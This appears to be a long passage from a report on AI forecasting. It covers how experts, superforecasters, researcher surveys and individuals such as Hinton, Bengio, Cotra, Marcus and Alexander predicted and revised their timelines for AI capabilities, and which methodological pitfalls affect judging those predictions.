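By June 2023, the best scores were about 70% on MATH and 86% on MMLU. Steinhardt had published his own predictions for 2023 after forecasters underestimated the 2022 results. He later judged that his predictions and the Metaculus crowd's had held up well, but that some other forecasters had again expected too little progress. MMLU has since become too easy to be much use for comparing the strongest models. They now score above 90% on similar benchmarks, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

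Neither benchmark tests exactly the ability that Marcus and Davis thought was missing. Many MMLU questions require one piece of specialist knowledge, and the model only has to pick from four options. A MATH problem may take many steps, but the solver has to discover them, as with a proof. The benchmarks are relevant to multi-step factual questions mainly because larger models and written reasoning helped with all three. Someone who underestimated those methods on MATH would probably have underestimated them on factual questions too, but the contest did not test this.

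### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which compared forecasts from 80 experts, some of them in AI, with those from 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts individually, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* adds that participants had incentives to be accurate. For long-run questions, whose answers would come too late to use for scoring, a method called reciprocal scoring rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

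For some questions, forecasters predicted the best scores in mid-2025 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. For another, they predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and systems reached that standard in July 2025. When the institute scored the tournament that year, it calculated how much probability each group had given to the results.

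| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | About 21% | About 9% |
| MMLU score | 25% | About 7% |
| QuALITY score | About 44% | About 20% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | About 9% | About 2% |

These are the chances the forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one on each of the three benchmarks. If forecasters are well calibrated, such figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Every figure here was below 50%, and the superforecasters' were all about 20% or lower, so both experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress. The experts were less surprised, and their forecast was reasonable on QuALITY, the closest of the three benchmarks to factual question answering.

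The four results are not fully independent, because the same few companies produced the leading models and the same advances, especially reasoning models, raised several scores at once. A forecaster in 2022 who did not foresee reasoning models would have been wrong about both MATH and the Olympiad for that reason.

The two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament as a whole, despite the experts' advantage on these questions. Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity.

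### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to make specific predictions about AI and score them as outcomes become known. The wording of one of its best-known results, about three scenarios for AI in 2030, has already caused trouble. The institute called the fastest scenario "rapid".

The experts were asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but corrected its report after a critic objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

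The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose the rapid scenario can be very different from the probability the expert gives that scenario. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be slower than the rapid scenario but thinks 23% of the panel will wrongly judge it to have been rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and that the whole panel will judge the outcome correctly. Both would answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance.

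The wording also affects how anyone can score the forecast. If 60% of the panel chooses the rapid scenario in 2030, the average expert's forecast of the panel's opinion will have been off by 37 percentage points, but that error will not show what probability the experts had given to rapid progress itself. A forecast of a benchmark score avoids this problem but covers only what the benchmark measures.

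## Who moved their dates for human-level AI, and why?

Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, AI researchers as a group brought their date for human-level AI forward by 13 years. Several well-known individuals shortened theirs at about the same time, and most cited the general performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4. None of them singled out multi-step factual questions, though Geoffrey Hinton and Douglas Hofstadter mentioned similar abilities. Other experts kept their views, and one widely followed forecast has recently moved later.

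### The survey dates

AI Impacts asks researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when this will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts asks a separate group about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reaches 50% probability.

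| Survey taken | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. Portfolio reports the dates in the last row, which are from the survey published in September 2026. For the 2022 survey, Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060.

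In 2016, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061, 45 years away. It moved one year earlier over the next six years, 13 years earlier in the following fourteen months, and five years earlier in the fourteen months after that. By the end of 2024 the forecast date was 2042, 18 years away. The wait had shortened by 27 years, 19 because the forecast moved earlier and eight because time had passed.

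Researchers moved their early dates much less than their later ones. In 2022, they gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2029, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2027. They mostly shifted probability from the second half of the century to the first.

### How far the surveys are comparable

AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical, so changes in wording can't explain the 13-year drop. The first two surveys went to authors at two conferences, and the 2023 and 2024 surveys went to authors at six publication venues. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones, so the wider pool of respondents is unlikely to have caused the drop.

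Where respondents studied matters more. AI Impacts reported that in 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America in 74. If respondents from the Asian group had replaced North American ones in 10% of the sample, the average would have fallen by roughly four years without anyone changing their mind. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than others to respond, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so a more representative sample would probably have given an earlier date.

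The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey, and this could also make the date too late. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than those at the leading companies. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about their field.

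The wording of the question makes a large difference, as it does in forecasts for single tasks. In 2023, researchers who had to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who had to give probabilities for set years gave it an even chance within 34. Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022, so the fall between the two surveys is more certain than any of the dates.

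The dates for full automation are harder to explain. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet researchers have always put full automation more than 50 years after such a machine. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Researchers asked about occupations first have to consider specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, so perhaps they think of jobs that seem hard to automate. The 2042 date is for a machine that can do every task, so it is only one of two very different answers from AI researchers.

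The separate survey of 2019 also gave 2060, but for a lower standard, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Forecasting AI Progress* also reports a second round with 49 people from the 2016 survey, using the original definition. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance. The AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, compare different groups and do not follow individuals. The reasons anyone changed their mind have to come from people who have explained themselves in public.

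### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton, who helped develop the methods used to train neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said in an interview, quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That month he posted a new range of 5 to 20 years on Twitter, without much confidence.

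Hinton based his main argument on a comparison between the size of language models and the size of the brain. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. He estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, but said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, as Fortune (2023) reported. He reasoned that if a network with about 1% of the connections can store so much more, its learning algorithm may be better than the brain's. He had long assumed that making computer models more like the brain would make them more capable.

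A weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4 trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge may reflect the amount of material rather than a better way of learning from it. Hinton replied that such models can also learn new things quickly, from a few examples.

Reasoning was a smaller part of his evidence. According to another Fortune article (2023), he told the BBC that GPT-4 far exceeded a person in general knowledge and could already do simple reasoning, though not as well as people. At a conference that week, he described a puzzle in which some rooms of a house are white, some blue and some yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised painting the blue rooms yellow. A model has to join several facts to solve this, but the question contains them all, so the model doesn't have to recall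 them as it would for a question about Ella Fitzgerald.

AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi*, a report on the conference, also attributes his change of mind to large language models, particularly GPT-4. His view has not changed much since. In June 2026 he predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and might match Einstein within about 20 years, according to Fortune (2026).

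### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, explained his revision in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He wrote that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. He cited the leap made by systems such as ChatGPT, whose conversation was becoming hard to distinguish from a person's.

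This is evidence about fluent language in general, since Bengio did not mention questions that require joining facts. He shortened his estimate even though, in the months before his testimony, he had argued that large language models were still weak at deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which is a related ability. This is possible partly because someone who has just seen one supposedly distant goal reached may expect the remaining ones to take less time too.

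Hinton and Bengio described their earlier views after changing them, and people can misremember how surprised they were or how firmly they held their old opinions. Hofstadter and Ajeya Cotra left better records because each had published a view before revising it.

### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and formal systems. In June 2022 he described in The Economist how he and a colleague had tested GPT-3 with absurd questions. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it didn't know it had no idea what it was talking about.

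A year later, in a podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. When asked what he meant by "soon", he said part of him thought five years, part of him 20, and part of him had no idea. His 2022 essay gave no date, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

Hofstadter described a series of achievements he had not expected from computers, starting with the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and continuing with Go, translation, intelligible answers to difficult questions, and poetry. Chess and Go can't explain a change after June 2022, because computers had beaten the best players of both by 2017. The later achievements all involve language, and answering difficult questions is closer to the subject of this report than anything Bengio named. But Hofstadter did not say that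 the questions required combining facts, and his own test in 2022 measured whether a model notices that a question makes no sense.

He was also puzzled that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could produce anything like deep thought. Written steps partly explain this, because they send intermediate results back through the network.

He was alarmed about the future, but he did not admire the models. In The Atlantic in July 2023, he strongly criticized an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice.

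### Ajeya Cotra

Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the most explicit revision of the four. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The survey used a different standard, AI that does every task better than people, so its dates and hers are not directly comparable.

Her 2020 report used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then estimated when someone could afford it. One important variable was how long a model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts text gets feedback at every token, but one that runs a research project may get none for months. If it can learn only from complete projects, training it takes vastly more computation.

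In August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. Among her reasons were these:

- She now had a lower bar in mind. AI that automated most AI research might be enough, because it would speed up everything that followed, and programming has the quick feedback that suits machine learning.
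- Training on short tasks, such as predicting the next token, seemed more likely to be enough.
- Larger models had continued to improve, and she had seen no strong evidence that the trend was about to end.

The second and third reasons could partly involve multi-step questions. A model that learns to answer them by predicting text is learning a more complicated skill from training on a very short task. But Cotra did not give this example as her reason, and most of her argument was about computation and the automation of research. She also published her update three months before ChatGPT came out, so its popularity can't have influenced her.

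### Bryan Caplan's bet

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, never gave a date for human-level AI, but he did bet on AI's exam grades, which are much easier to check. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course. It scored 31 out of 100, which he graded as a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, that no AI would get an A on at least five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029.

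In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 73 on the same exam, an A on Caplan's scale. He had already put the questions and his suggested answers online, so GPT-4 might have seen them. He tried a newer exam, and GPT-4 got an A again. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had "cried wolf for decades" but that GPT-4 was "the wolf".

Caplan had allowed six years for a change that, on these two exams, took about three months. His exams are closer to multi-step questions than most of the evidence above, because a student has to recall an economic principle, apply it to an unfamiliar claim and draw a conclusion. But Caplan also grades the student's written explanation, so his results don't show whether the rise from 31 to 73 came from better knowledge of economics, better reasoning, clearer explanation or all three.

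### Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun

Marcus did not accept that the success of language models had answered his criticisms. In March 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus, which argued that larger networks would remain unreliable unless they handled symbols explicitly. A few months later he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that human-level AI would not arrive by 2029. His proposed tests included understanding films and novels well enough to answer questions about them, and working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. At the end of 2024 he made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten tasks to be judged at the end of 2027.

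His reasons have been fairly consistent. Language models still confidently state falsehoods, and he thinks this is because they lack a reliable internal model of the world. Newer systems improved by running computer code as part of their reasoning, and in 2025 he counted this as a success for combining neural networks with symbols, which he had long recommended.

He has a point about those systems, since a program that runs code does manipulate symbols in the ordinary sense. But that doesn't justify the stronger claim in his book with Davis, that deep learning would not solve the problem of reading and answering such questions. PaLM succeeded on StrategyQA with only a neural network and a prompt.

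LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, also thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Later language models answered such questions correctly, but LeCun kept his general view that people and animals learn how the world works mostly by observing it, and that language carries too little of that information.

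In 2023 he added a mathematical argument. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that it can never recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct 37% of the time and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. The same calculation shows why long chains of facts are difficult, but here the result depends mostly on the assumption that errors are final. A model can correct an earlier mistake, and many token choices, such as between two synonyms, don't affect whether the answer is right. Writing out steps made LaMDA far more accurate on the sentences about sport, though it would usually make models less accurate if the formula described them well.

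LeCun's dates have moved a little, though not because of language models. In March 2024 he said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That October he said it would take several years, if not a decade, with a real possibility that it would take far longer. He expected human-level AI to come from systems that learn to predict events in the physical world.

Many researchers also believe that something important is missing, including some who expect human-level AI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 52.4% said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In the same poll, 66% said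 that AGI already existed or would within five years, so at least 18% must hold both views. The sample is small, but it shows that researchers who expect AGI soon are not always confident in current methods.

### Metaculus moves later

Metaculus forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. On one question, they predict when developers will announce the first "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass four tests. It must hold a convincing conversation in a form of Turing test, score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas (the pronoun puzzles mentioned earlier), do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to explore all of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is a far lower standard than high-level machine intelligence.

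In the spring of 2022, Google announced PaLM, and DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. The community's date for human-level AI then fell from around 2040 to the late 2020s. In August 2025 the forecast was April 2027, but by July 2026 it had moved to August 2028.

Most of that 16-month delay could have come from time passing without the event happening. In August 2025 the forecast date was 20 months away. If forecasters had kept giving the event the same chance of happening each month, 11 months later the date would still have been 20 months away, in March 2028. Only the remaining five months would need another explanation.

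A community forecast doesn't come with a single set of reasons, so any explanation is partly a guess. The question's exact wording probably matters. It requires one system to pass all four tests, and companies have little reason to test a model on an old video game or enter it in a Turing test modelled on a discontinued prize. A forecaster could therefore expect faster progress in AI and still give a later date. None of the four tests involves multi-step factual questions, so the series is at best indirect evidence about the effect of that ability.

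### How much can this one ability explain?

The timing of the surveys suggests that progress on multi-step factual questions had little separate effect on forecasts. By June 2022, GPT-3 had been answering trivia from memory for two years, and PaLM had done well on StrategyQA by writing out its steps. Researchers who answered the survey that summer still gave 2060 as the date for high-level machine intelligence, one year earlier than in 2016. The drop to 2047 came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

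Most researchers may not have noticed the earlier results. Few AI researchers work on question answering, and many probably tried a language model only when ChatGPT made it easy. If so, the ability to answer multi-step questions could have influenced them a year late, as part of a general impression that these systems could reason. AI Impacts calls the period between the two surveys "an eventful fourteen months", which also included GPT-4's results on professional exams, better programming tools and two widely publicized open letters about the risks of AI.

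Forecasts for individual tasks don't suggest a strong effect either. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both moved earlier by an average of only one year, and those for the two harder kinds of question answering moved later. If better question answering had driven the 13-year change, the forecasts for question answering should have moved earlier too.

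Going by the individual statements, the ability to answer multi-step questions may have played a somewhat larger role. Hinton cited simple reasoning, Hofstadter cited answers to difficult questions, and Caplan changed his mind over an exam that required several steps. In each case, the ability arrived in the same model as wide knowledge and fluent writing. Of these people, only Cotra listed her reasons separately, and multi-step questions were not among them.

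## What should a forecaster conclude from this surprise?

Because language models came to answer multi-step factual questions, a forecaster should put somewhat less trust in claims that other AI tasks need a breakthrough. How much less depends on how closely those tasks resemble factual questions, and on whether the forecaster picked this example because the models had succeeded. Success at one kind of task is also weak evidence of when models will master another.

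### The argument from past surprises

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a plain version of the argument in *My Bet*, a June 2022 essay. He described a cycle in which a company shows off a new model, and a critic (usually Marcus) finds easy tasks that it fails and concludes that they require real intelligence. Within a few months or years a larger model can do those tasks, and critics move on to slightly harder ones.

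Alexander took nine prompts from a January 2020 article by Marcus, all of which GPT-2 had failed, and gave them to a later version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. One prompt was "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent", which takes two steps, from Mykonos to Greece and from Greece to its language. GPT-2 had completed it with "Creole", and the later model with "Greek".

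The argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Experts said that a task needed a breakthrough.
2. Models then did the task without one.
3. The obstacles that remain are similar.
4. Claims that those obstacles need breakthroughs therefore deserve less weight.

Alexander accepted that Marcus might still be right about language models in general, because fixing particular faults does not necessarily make a program intelligent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would greet a user again if the user typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation. A programmer could fix that fault, and many others like it, without making ELIZA intelligent.

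### Did experts say it needed a breakthrough?

Anyone who remembers only critics like Marcus and Davis will overestimate how surprised the field was. Marcus and Davis saw question answering as a remote goal, but AI researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to handle factual questions within about ten years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the survey's 32 milestones and judged the forecasts "just right" overall, much as Levermore had.

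The claim that experts were too cautious is still partly right, because forecasters underestimated progress on exams and mathematics. But that pattern covers only a few areas over a few years, and the same researchers were too optimistic about robots.

Alexander and Marcus also disagreed less than their exchanges suggested. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander gave only a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive without another "paradigm shift" (a fundamental change of approach). In his reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance of needing one at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. He also objected that he had never claimed proof, and that he regarded the failures of large models as evidence. Both men thought a paradigm shift would probably be needed, so a forecaster who moved from 90% to 60% would still expect one.

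### Did models do it without a breakthrough?

The answer depends on which of the four kinds of change, from larger models to new architectures, counts as a breakthrough. Under the fairly clear test Marcus adopted in 2022, it would be a breakthrough to use a language model as one component of a larger system with a memory that could store and retrieve symbolic statements, but not to scale up existing networks.

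Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't pass this test, since PaLM was the same network with and without the worked examples. A critic could fairly reply that the written steps help by acting as a memory, because the model writes facts down and reads them back. But nobody had to build that memory or design its symbols, although Marcus and Davis had expected that someone would have to.

It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning was a breakthrough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning models a "paradigm shift". In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander himself lists chain of thought and the extra computation that models spend on answering as a landmark discovery of 2024, in the same list as deep learning and the Transformer. Anyone who agrees with him can't also cite reasoning models as proof that no breakthrough was necessary.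 The earlier results on StrategyQA don't have this problem, because PaLM wasn't trained with reinforcement learning.

Marcus now argues that the change he wanted has happened. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he discusses the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He found a central component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, written as ordinary if-then rules, and he therefore counts Claude Code as a combination of neural networks and symbols. By the same standard, a language model with a search engine is a combined system, so its success on BrowseComp is no evidence that neural networks suffice by themselves. But if-then rules are as old as programming, and if a "breakthrough" only requires connecting a model to ordinary software, needing one is not much of an obstacle.

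For forecasting dates, how long a new method takes to appear matters more than how it is labelled. Chain-of-thought prompting appeared less than two years after GPT-3. o1 similarly led a participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online debate, to think that leading laboratories can find new methods when old ones stop producing improvements.

Alexander goes further and argues that even a forecaster who is sure that AI needs another breakthrough should allow for one soon. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. A simple version that reproduces his figures is

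P(no successor within s years) = t / (t + s),

where t is the age of the current approach. The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the 25% point is a little over five years away.

The rule is crude. In 2009, the most recent landmark on Alexander's list was 42 years old, so the rule would have given deep learning a 2% chance of arriving within a year, but it arrived in 2010. A more serious problem is that the rule estimates the wait for some advance of a given size, and that advance may not remove the obstacle a forecaster cares about.

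### Are the remaining obstacles similar?

Generalizing from multi-step factual questions to other tasks is the weakest step in the argument, because these questions suit language models unusually well. People have written down the facts many times, the question determines the steps, and the answer is short and easy to check. Even among these questions, models did far better when the bridge entity (the intermediate answer) was a country than when it was a year, most likely because there is more relevant text about countries.

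The precedent of factual questions is weaker evidence about tasks that people seldom describe in writing. AI took longer to learn to fold laundry, for example, than researchers had expected in 2016. Scientists also write little about the many small decisions they make over months of work. Reinforcement learning can partly replace missing text, because a model can learn from its own attempts, but this works best when a program can quickly check the result. Forecasters should therefore give the precedent more weight in mathematics and programming than in a task such as managing a company, where there is little text to learn from and results take years to judge.

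Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* raises a more general objection. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, because the only known chess players were people, who can also do many other things. Programmers then found a method that had very little to do with general intelligence. People could see how chess differed from other kinds of thinking only in hindsight. If this happens regularly, the tasks that remain unsolved will tend to be those without such a method, and they will be less like the solved tasks than they first appear.

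Language models are a less extreme case than chess programs, because one model can do many tasks. Alexander pointed out in 2022 that a single system could by then both write poetry and play chess. That is some reason to expect success on one task to carry over to others, though it doesn't show which ones.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far one success should move a forecaster. The numbers here are invented. Let H be the hypothesis that obstacles of this kind yield to scale and modest changes of method. Suppose that a forecaster's credence in H, or degree of belief in it, is 30%. If H is true, models have a 0.8 probability of succeeding at a given task by a certain date. If H is false, the probability is 0.3, since models may succeed at some tasks anyway. After a success,

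P(H | success) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53.

The forecaster's credence rises from 30% to about 53%. A failure would have lowered it to about 11%.

This calculation assumes that the forecaster chose the task before knowing the result. Suppose instead that an enthusiast looks through ten tasks and mentions only one that models have mastered. If the results are independent, the probability of finding at least one success is

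- 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or almost exactly 1, if H is true;
- 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, if H is false.

The enthusiast would almost certainly have had a success to report in either case, so hearing about it should barely change the forecaster's mind.

| What the forecaster learns | Credence in H |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| A task chosen beforehand succeeded | 53% |
| At least one of three tasks succeeded | 39% |
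| At least one of ten tasks succeeded | 31% |
| Of ten tasks listed beforehand, seven succeeded | 91% |
| Of ten tasks listed beforehand, five succeeded | 10% |

The last two rows show why a complete list is much more informative than a single example, but they exaggerate the difference because results on different tasks are not independent. One new model or training method can raise many scores at once, so seven successes may amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

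The questions in *Rebooting AI* fall somewhere between a fair test and a hand-picked success. Marcus and Davis published them before language models could answer such questions, so nobody wrote them afterwards to make the models look good. But the book contains many other tests, and people who cite it as a failed prediction naturally remember the ones that models later passed. Given the numbers above, a reasonable credence would lie between 31% and 53%. Scoring every test in the book would narrow that range.

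### Retesting only the failures

A related bias affects comparisons between old and new models. Alexander tested the newer model only on prompts that the older one got wrong, so he could not have detected any prompts that the newer one handled worse. Davis noticed this problem, and Marcus quoted him in his June 2022 reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*

The bias can show an improvement where there is none. Suppose two models each answer a random half of 100 questions correctly. A researcher gives the second model only the 50 questions that the first got wrong, and it gets about 25 right. The score appears to have risen from 0% to 50%, although the models are equally good, because the second test leaves out the roughly 25 questions that only the first model answered correctly.

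Davis had also begun comparing the two versions of GPT-3 on the full set of questions that he and Marcus had used for a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers and got some old questions right, but did worse on others. Alexander had tried six prompts from that article and scored the newer model at 4.5 out of 6, but the improvement on the full set was much smaller.

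*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* has the same weakness. It reports that GPT-4 solved 15 problems that had exposed failures in GPT-3. Progress this large is unlikely to be an illusion, but we can't measure its size using only problems that an earlier model failed.

### Listing predictions in advance

Writing down the tasks and the marking rules beforehand removes most of these problems. Alexander did this in June 2022, when he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions by June 2025. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* lists the five prompts they used, including one for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. The model would produce ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for three of the five prompts.

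The task resembles combining facts, because the model has to attach each property to the right object. In early pictures, the lipstick was often on the astronaut when the prompt had asked for it on the fox. Vitor thought a true solution might be as hard as building human-level AI.

| Date | Best result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | 1 of 5 | Outside graders |
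| January 2024 | 2 of 5 | Outside graders |
| December 2024 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the agreed judge confirming the win |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won. Readers objected, professional graders looked at the pictures and credited him with one of the five prompts, and he agreed to wait. Without fixed prompts and an outside judge, the bet might have been recorded as a three-year prediction that came true in three months. He had expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research", so he was right that models would improve but too optimistic about how quickly.

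Predictions can also name conditions instead of dates. Marcus promised in 2022 to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was simply a larger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Nobody is likely to build such a model, because developers have since changed much more than size. Alexander gave dates for some of his predictions. For example, he gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes on practical reasoning. That prediction is easier to score, though people may still argue about which mistakes are embarrassing.

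### What a failed prompt shows

A model that fails on one prompt may succeed on another. When Alexander tried "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", the later GPT-3 continued with "Spanish". He thought this was a sensible guess, because an American who grew up speaking English rarely says so. When he instead used a sentence about the first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered "English". The model already had the information, but the first prompt didn't require it.

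Researchers use the word elicitation for the prompts, tools and settings that draw an ability out of a model. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that any large model may have entire areas of competence that stay hidden until someone happens to try the right input, because it accepts any text. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic.

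A model's latest score may understate what it can already do, as PaLM's score on StrategyQA did when it answered immediately. Trends in scores also combine the effects of better models and better ways of using them. Suppose that last year's model scored 40% and this year's scores 60% with a new prompt. If last year's model would have scored 55% with that prompt, only 5 of the 20 points came from the new model. A forecaster who attributes all 20 points to training will misjudge how soon the next gain could come, because prompts can improve overnight.

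Elicitation can also become an excuse, since a forecaster can always blame a failure on the prompt. Some rewordings give away part of the answer. One of Marcus's prompts described keys left in a pub and continued "My keys are now", and the model placed them in a purse. Alexander then asked where someone's keys are if they leave them on a table in a bar and go home, and the model correctly answered that they were on the table. His question was clearer, but it also spelled out the answer. A fairer method is to choose the new wording using one set of questions and then test it on another.

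Critics' access to a model also matters. Marcus and Davis had to borrow someone else's access to GPT-3 for their 2020 article and tried about 150 examples. They tested the image generator DALL-E 2 on only 14. Critics who make so few attempts can show that a model fails, but they have little chance of finding a prompt that would make it succeed.

### What a correct answer shows

Success on a prompt can be just as misleading as failure. In 2022, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question considerably improved GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks. Davis tried it on a question about when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, will be alive again. The model produced a series of reasoning steps, but they didn't make sense. It said that someone must bury the cow and then a new cow must be born, so the answer was nine months.

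Alexander's bet shows how far a pass mark can be from reliability. If a model gets each picture right with probability q, its chance of getting at least one right in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

With q = 0.1, this is about 65%. If the prompts are equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that gets nine pictures out of ten wrong would still pass at least three of the five prompts about 77% of the time. The winning model, GPT-4o, got all five right on the first try, which is much better than the terms required, but a model with a 55% success rate would do the same about one time in twenty.

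Winning the bet didn't settle whether the model could handle such prompts in general. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but rejected his claim that AI had mastered combining parts in pictures. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they might have been in the training data. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander also reported that the model couldn't get a longer prompt of his own quite right.

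Marcus found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. But a critic who searches for failures and reports the ones he finds also selects his evidence. A determined tester can collect six failures in an afternoon from a model that is right 99% of the time. Forecasting usefulness requires the failure rate on a random sample of new tasks, which neither man measured. Marcus did acknowledge that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2.

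### Judgement, trends and markets

Expert judgement about obstacles is useful because it is specific. Marcus and Davis correctly saw that systems needed a way to store and use intermediate results. But they were wrong about what would provide it, and knowing that it was missing did not let them predict how long it would take to develop. Such judgements are more useful for identifying tasks that may lag behind than for predicting when they will be solved.

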